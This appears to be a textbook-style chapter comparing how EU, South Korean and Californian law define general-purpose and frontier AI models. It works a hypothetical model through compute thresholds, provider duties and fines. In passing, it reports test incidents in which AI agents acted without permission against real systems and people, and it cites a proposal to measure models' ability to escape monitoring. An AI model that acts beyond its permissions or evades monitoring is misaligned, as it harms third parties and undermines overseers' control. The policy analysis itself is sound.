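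Lists of uses don't cover harm that happens during development. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If an incident happened while a company was still testing a model, the company could argue that the exemption applies. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test can do harm before anyone has decided what it is for, so a list of uses is little help. This is one argument for also regulating the models that developers use to build such agents. The EU has a separate legal category for general-purpose AI models.

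## How laws define AI models with no fixed purpose

A list of high-risk uses works for a program that scores borrowers, because its developer knows what the program is for, but not for a language model whose customers will decide later whether to use it for hiring, homework or games. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to training. Developers train a credit-scoring program on labeled examples of one task, whereas they train a language model to fill in missing words across huge amounts of text. This method, called self-supervision, also helps the model with tasks that nobody trained it to do.

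The EU therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". These differ from the similarly named "general-purpose technologies", which have to be in wide use and to have prompted further inventions. An AI model can qualify as general-purpose on the day of its release, before any industry has used it.

### One model in three products

Suppose a company, Harrow, trains a language model called Tern and sells access to it. One customer builds Tern into a tutoring tool, another into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a third into a video game, where it generates a shopkeeper's lines. Under the EU's AI Act, Harrow is the provider of the model, and each customer is the provider of its own system.

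| Product | High-risk? | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Yes, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses | Manage risks, check data, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| Tutoring tool | Yes if it grades pupils, but probably not if it only explains things | The same if it is high-risk; otherwise mainly tell pupils that they are dealing with AI |
| Game | No | Tell players that the shopkeeper is AI, unless this is obvious |

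Employers who use the hiring tool also have duties, such as assigning someone to oversee it and telling applicants that they use it. Harrow's duties are the same whatever its customers build. It must document the model, give customers the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk under the Act, Harrow must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

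If Harrow also sells Tern as a chatbot for any purpose, the chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, another category in the Act. Like the bank that repurposes a general prediction tool, an employer who starts using the chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system.

Wang and colleagues doubt that rules for the model itself can achieve much. The same model can write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable content, draft legal documents, which may invent facts or leak secrets, and write code, which may have security flaws. A rule that covers all three has to leave out most of what makes each one risky, so the researchers expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

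This is convincing for the risk that the hiring tool discriminates, which depends on how the tool uses Tern, but less so for dangers that come with the model. If Tern can give expert help with making a biological weapon, all three products may inherit that ability even though none of their makers wanted it, and Harrow is in the best position to find and remove it. The Act's two sets of rules suit these two kinds of risk fairly well, but only if lawmakers can say which models are general-purpose.

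### What "generality" means

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model, and it mentions self-supervision on a large amount of data as a typical training method but doesn't require it.

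The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so it has much the same gap for harm during testing as the rules for AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers each described AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

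This functional definition uses AI's breadth as a criterion. A model with too many applications to list qualifies because it has so many. But someone still has to count the tasks, and the Act doesn't explain how. A model that translates between 50 languages could be doing 50 tasks or one. Economists had the same trouble with the screw, which has a great many uses that all amount to fastening things together.

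Under an introductory recital in the Act, a model should count as having significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission used a different measure, the amount of computation that training takes.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to train a model. There are two thresholds in the EU:

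- Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.
- Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model presumably poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

For most language models, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six.

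Suppose Tern has 100 billion parameters and Harrow trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13}$, or $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is 90 times the guidelines' threshold, so Tern is almost certainly a general-purpose AI model, but it is 10% below the threshold for systemic risk. With another 2 trillion tokens, the total would be $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and the presumption would apply, though Harrow's customers might not notice any difference.

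The formula also implies that a model with the recital's one billion parameters reaches the Commission's threshold of $10^{23}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which is certainly a large amount of data.

Compute also helps determine when a customer has changed a model enough to become a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this happens when the customer's further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Tern, that threshold is $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If the recruitment company trained all of Tern's parameters on a billion tokens of job applications, it would use about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold, so Harrow would remain the model's only provider.

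Compute can serve as a proxy for a model's breadth because predicting varied text takes varied knowledge. To guess the next word of a recipe, a contract or a mathematical proof, a model has to learn something about cooking, law or mathematics. Compute rises with the number of parameters, which lets the model store more knowledge, and with the amount of training text, which gives it more to learn.

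But the formula doesn't account for what the text is about. Fifteen trillion tokens of chess moves would give the same total as 15 trillion tokens from the web. A model's breadth comes from the variety of its training data, and compute correlates with breadth only because the developers who could afford the most compute have mostly used it to train on varied data.

### Narrow models above the line, capable models below it

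ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, shows how the proxy can include too much. It has 98 billion parameters, and its training took about $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the guidelines' threshold. It learned by self-supervision, predicting hidden parts of proteins. By the recital's test, it should display significant generality, although it deals only with proteins.

The guidelines avoid this result because they also require a model to generate language, images or video. They exempt models that pass both tests but do only one job, such as transcribing speech. These corrections are sensible, but they mean that the guidelines rely on the list of outputs and the exemption to separate broad models from narrow ones, because compute mostly distinguishes models by size.

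The proxy can also leave out capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how little compute some recent models needed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

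Suppose a better algorithm lets Harrow train an equally good version of Tern with half the operations, $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ instead of $1.02 \times 10^{25}$. The model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though its risk would be the same.

Pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, wouldn't be enough alone as a measure, though OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set shared limits on AI development. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The comparison between companies is rough because each measures loss on different data.

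Total compute does at least include that later training. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures include it too, and worries that the low totals undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. A commenter points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than $10^{26}$.

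Other critics think the thresholds are too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports on a proposed American safety threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the leading models used roughly $10^{27}$ operations, about 100 times the threshold, and that the threshold could burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison with leading models. If some record-setting models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks could still be right about smaller developers, because more of them will be able to afford $10^{25}$ operations as computing gets cheaper.

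These objections are hard to satisfy together because raising the threshold would spare more small developers but also leave out more models made capable by efficient training.

### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Harrow has to choose the number of parameters and tokens to book enough chips, so it can tell a regulator in advance roughly how much compute Tern will use. The Act relies on such estimates when it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching $10^{25}$ operations or learning that it will.

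Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and Wang and colleagues explain why the results are hard to interpret even then. An evaluator can check a credit-scoring program against loans whose outcome is known, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Evaluators instead use sets of sample problems, which often don't resemble what people do with the model. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to regulate uses instead of models, but it also helps explain why lawmakers who want to regulate models choose something they can count.

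*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to plan for changing the measure itself as well as the number, and Kaplan's disclosure illustrates why. Lowering a compute threshold would bring efficient models back under the law for a while, but further progress in algorithms would make the new number out of date too.

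Compute is easiest to defend as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and the Act partly uses it this way. A provider whose model is above the $10^{25}$ threshold can try to show that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The second correction is weaker because it depends on someone noticing a dangerous model, whereas developers above the threshold have to come forward.

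Anthropic proposes combining measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures would probably indicate risk better than compute does, but a regulator would still need some way to decide which companies to examine before it had the results.

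### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Few other places try to measure a model's breadth, even indirectly. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules in twenty jurisdictions that, by their criteria, have no company training the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU as a whole, France, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites. They accepted only original texts, not summaries or news reports, and they used AI to help extract provisions from much of the material. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The result was 101 documents, including laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. For each definition, the researchers recorded whether it mentioned any of six features:

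- large scale
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks
- training on large amounts of unlabeled data
- use as a foundation for other AI systems
- advanced performance
- potential for high impact

One paper found 52 definitions of AI models with no fixed purpose across 17 jurisdictions. Just over two thirds didn't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Most described what a model produces instead. "Generative AI" was a defined term in 27 of the definitions, and "general-purpose AI" in only eight.

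A program that only designs logos is generative but not general. Singapore's framework goes by the kind of content a model produces, so it would cover a small tool like this but not a model that could do many tasks without generating content. The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions mentioned all six features on Schwab and colleagues' list, though they acknowledge that they built the list partly from the EU's own Act.

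They also found that 58% of the documents set out rules or recommendations for such models without defining them. This figure overstates the problem, because the sample included laws that don't need a definition. A document could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, but also by addressing a risk specific to such models, including AI-generated fakes or cloned voices. A criminal law against fake intimate images can work without defining general-purpose models, since a court only has to look at the image and how someone made it.

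The lack of a definition matters more when a law puts duties on developers, because they need to know whether it applies to them. Half of the definitions cover models, while just four cover systems as the EU uses the word. Many of the others are unclear about which they cover. If a country's rule covered "generative AI" without defining the term, neither Harrow nor the game studio could be sure who had to comply.

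Only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold, and their definitions conflict even though both are clear. In the EU, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. South Korea's threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category. Changing either threshold wouldn't fully align the two laws, because compute alone is enough to create a presumption in the EU but is never enough to meet the Korean definition.

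### California's frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses training compute and developer size to determine who it covers and which duties they have. It defines foundation models as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. According to the National Law Review, a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training takes more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. The strictest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

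The table compares how the three laws would treat language models that differ in training compute.

| Training compute | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ (Tern) | General-purpose AI model | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | Systemic risk presumed | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Systemic risk presumed | Covered if it meets the two other tests | Frontier model |

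The revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but it applies only to companies that meet the compute test. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train isn't a frontier developer, while a start-up with almost no revenue that has trained one model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations is.

Kaplan's disclosure matters more for California than for the EU, because California's threshold is ten times higher. Most of the 2026 Claude models were apparently below it. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the law requires developers to publish a report only before they release a new frontier model, so a model below the threshold could set records without needing a report.

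The threshold could also take in more companies than lawmakers intended. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, warns of "scope creep" as AI development advances and cautions that the thresholds may not keep pace with training techniques. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. According to the department's *transparency in frontier ai act*, the aim is for "frontier developer" to cover developers at the frontier of AI. The department can only recommend a new threshold, whereas in the EU the Commission can change the threshold itself, subject to objections from Parliament and the member governments.

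### What a fine depends on

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If Harrow's turnover is €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so its maximum is €15 million. California's maximum penalty is much smaller, at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

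The extra 2 trillion tokens therefore change which fines Harrow could face. If training Tern took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, Harrow could face a fine for failing to document the model, but not for failing to test it for systemic risk unless the Commission had designated it. At $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, Harrow could face a fine for either failure. Since $6ND$ only estimates the computation, Harrow would be wise to record how much it actually used.

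The lower boundary is less certain. The guidelines' figure of $10^{23}$ is only indicative and does not appear in the Act. Suppose a developer used an efficient method to train a model with $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and the model could tutor, rank applicants and write a shopkeeper's lines about as well as Tern. The Commission could argue that the model displays significant generality despite the low total. The developer could reply that it had relied on the Commission's number, and the EU's courts would have to interpret the Act.

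The definition of a general-purpose AI model also matters more for now than the list of high-risk uses, because the EU has postponed the rules for listed uses until December 2027. If the hiring tool rejected qualified applicants today because of a fault in Tern, the Commission could investigate whether Harrow had met its duties as the model's provider, but the company that sold the tool would not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
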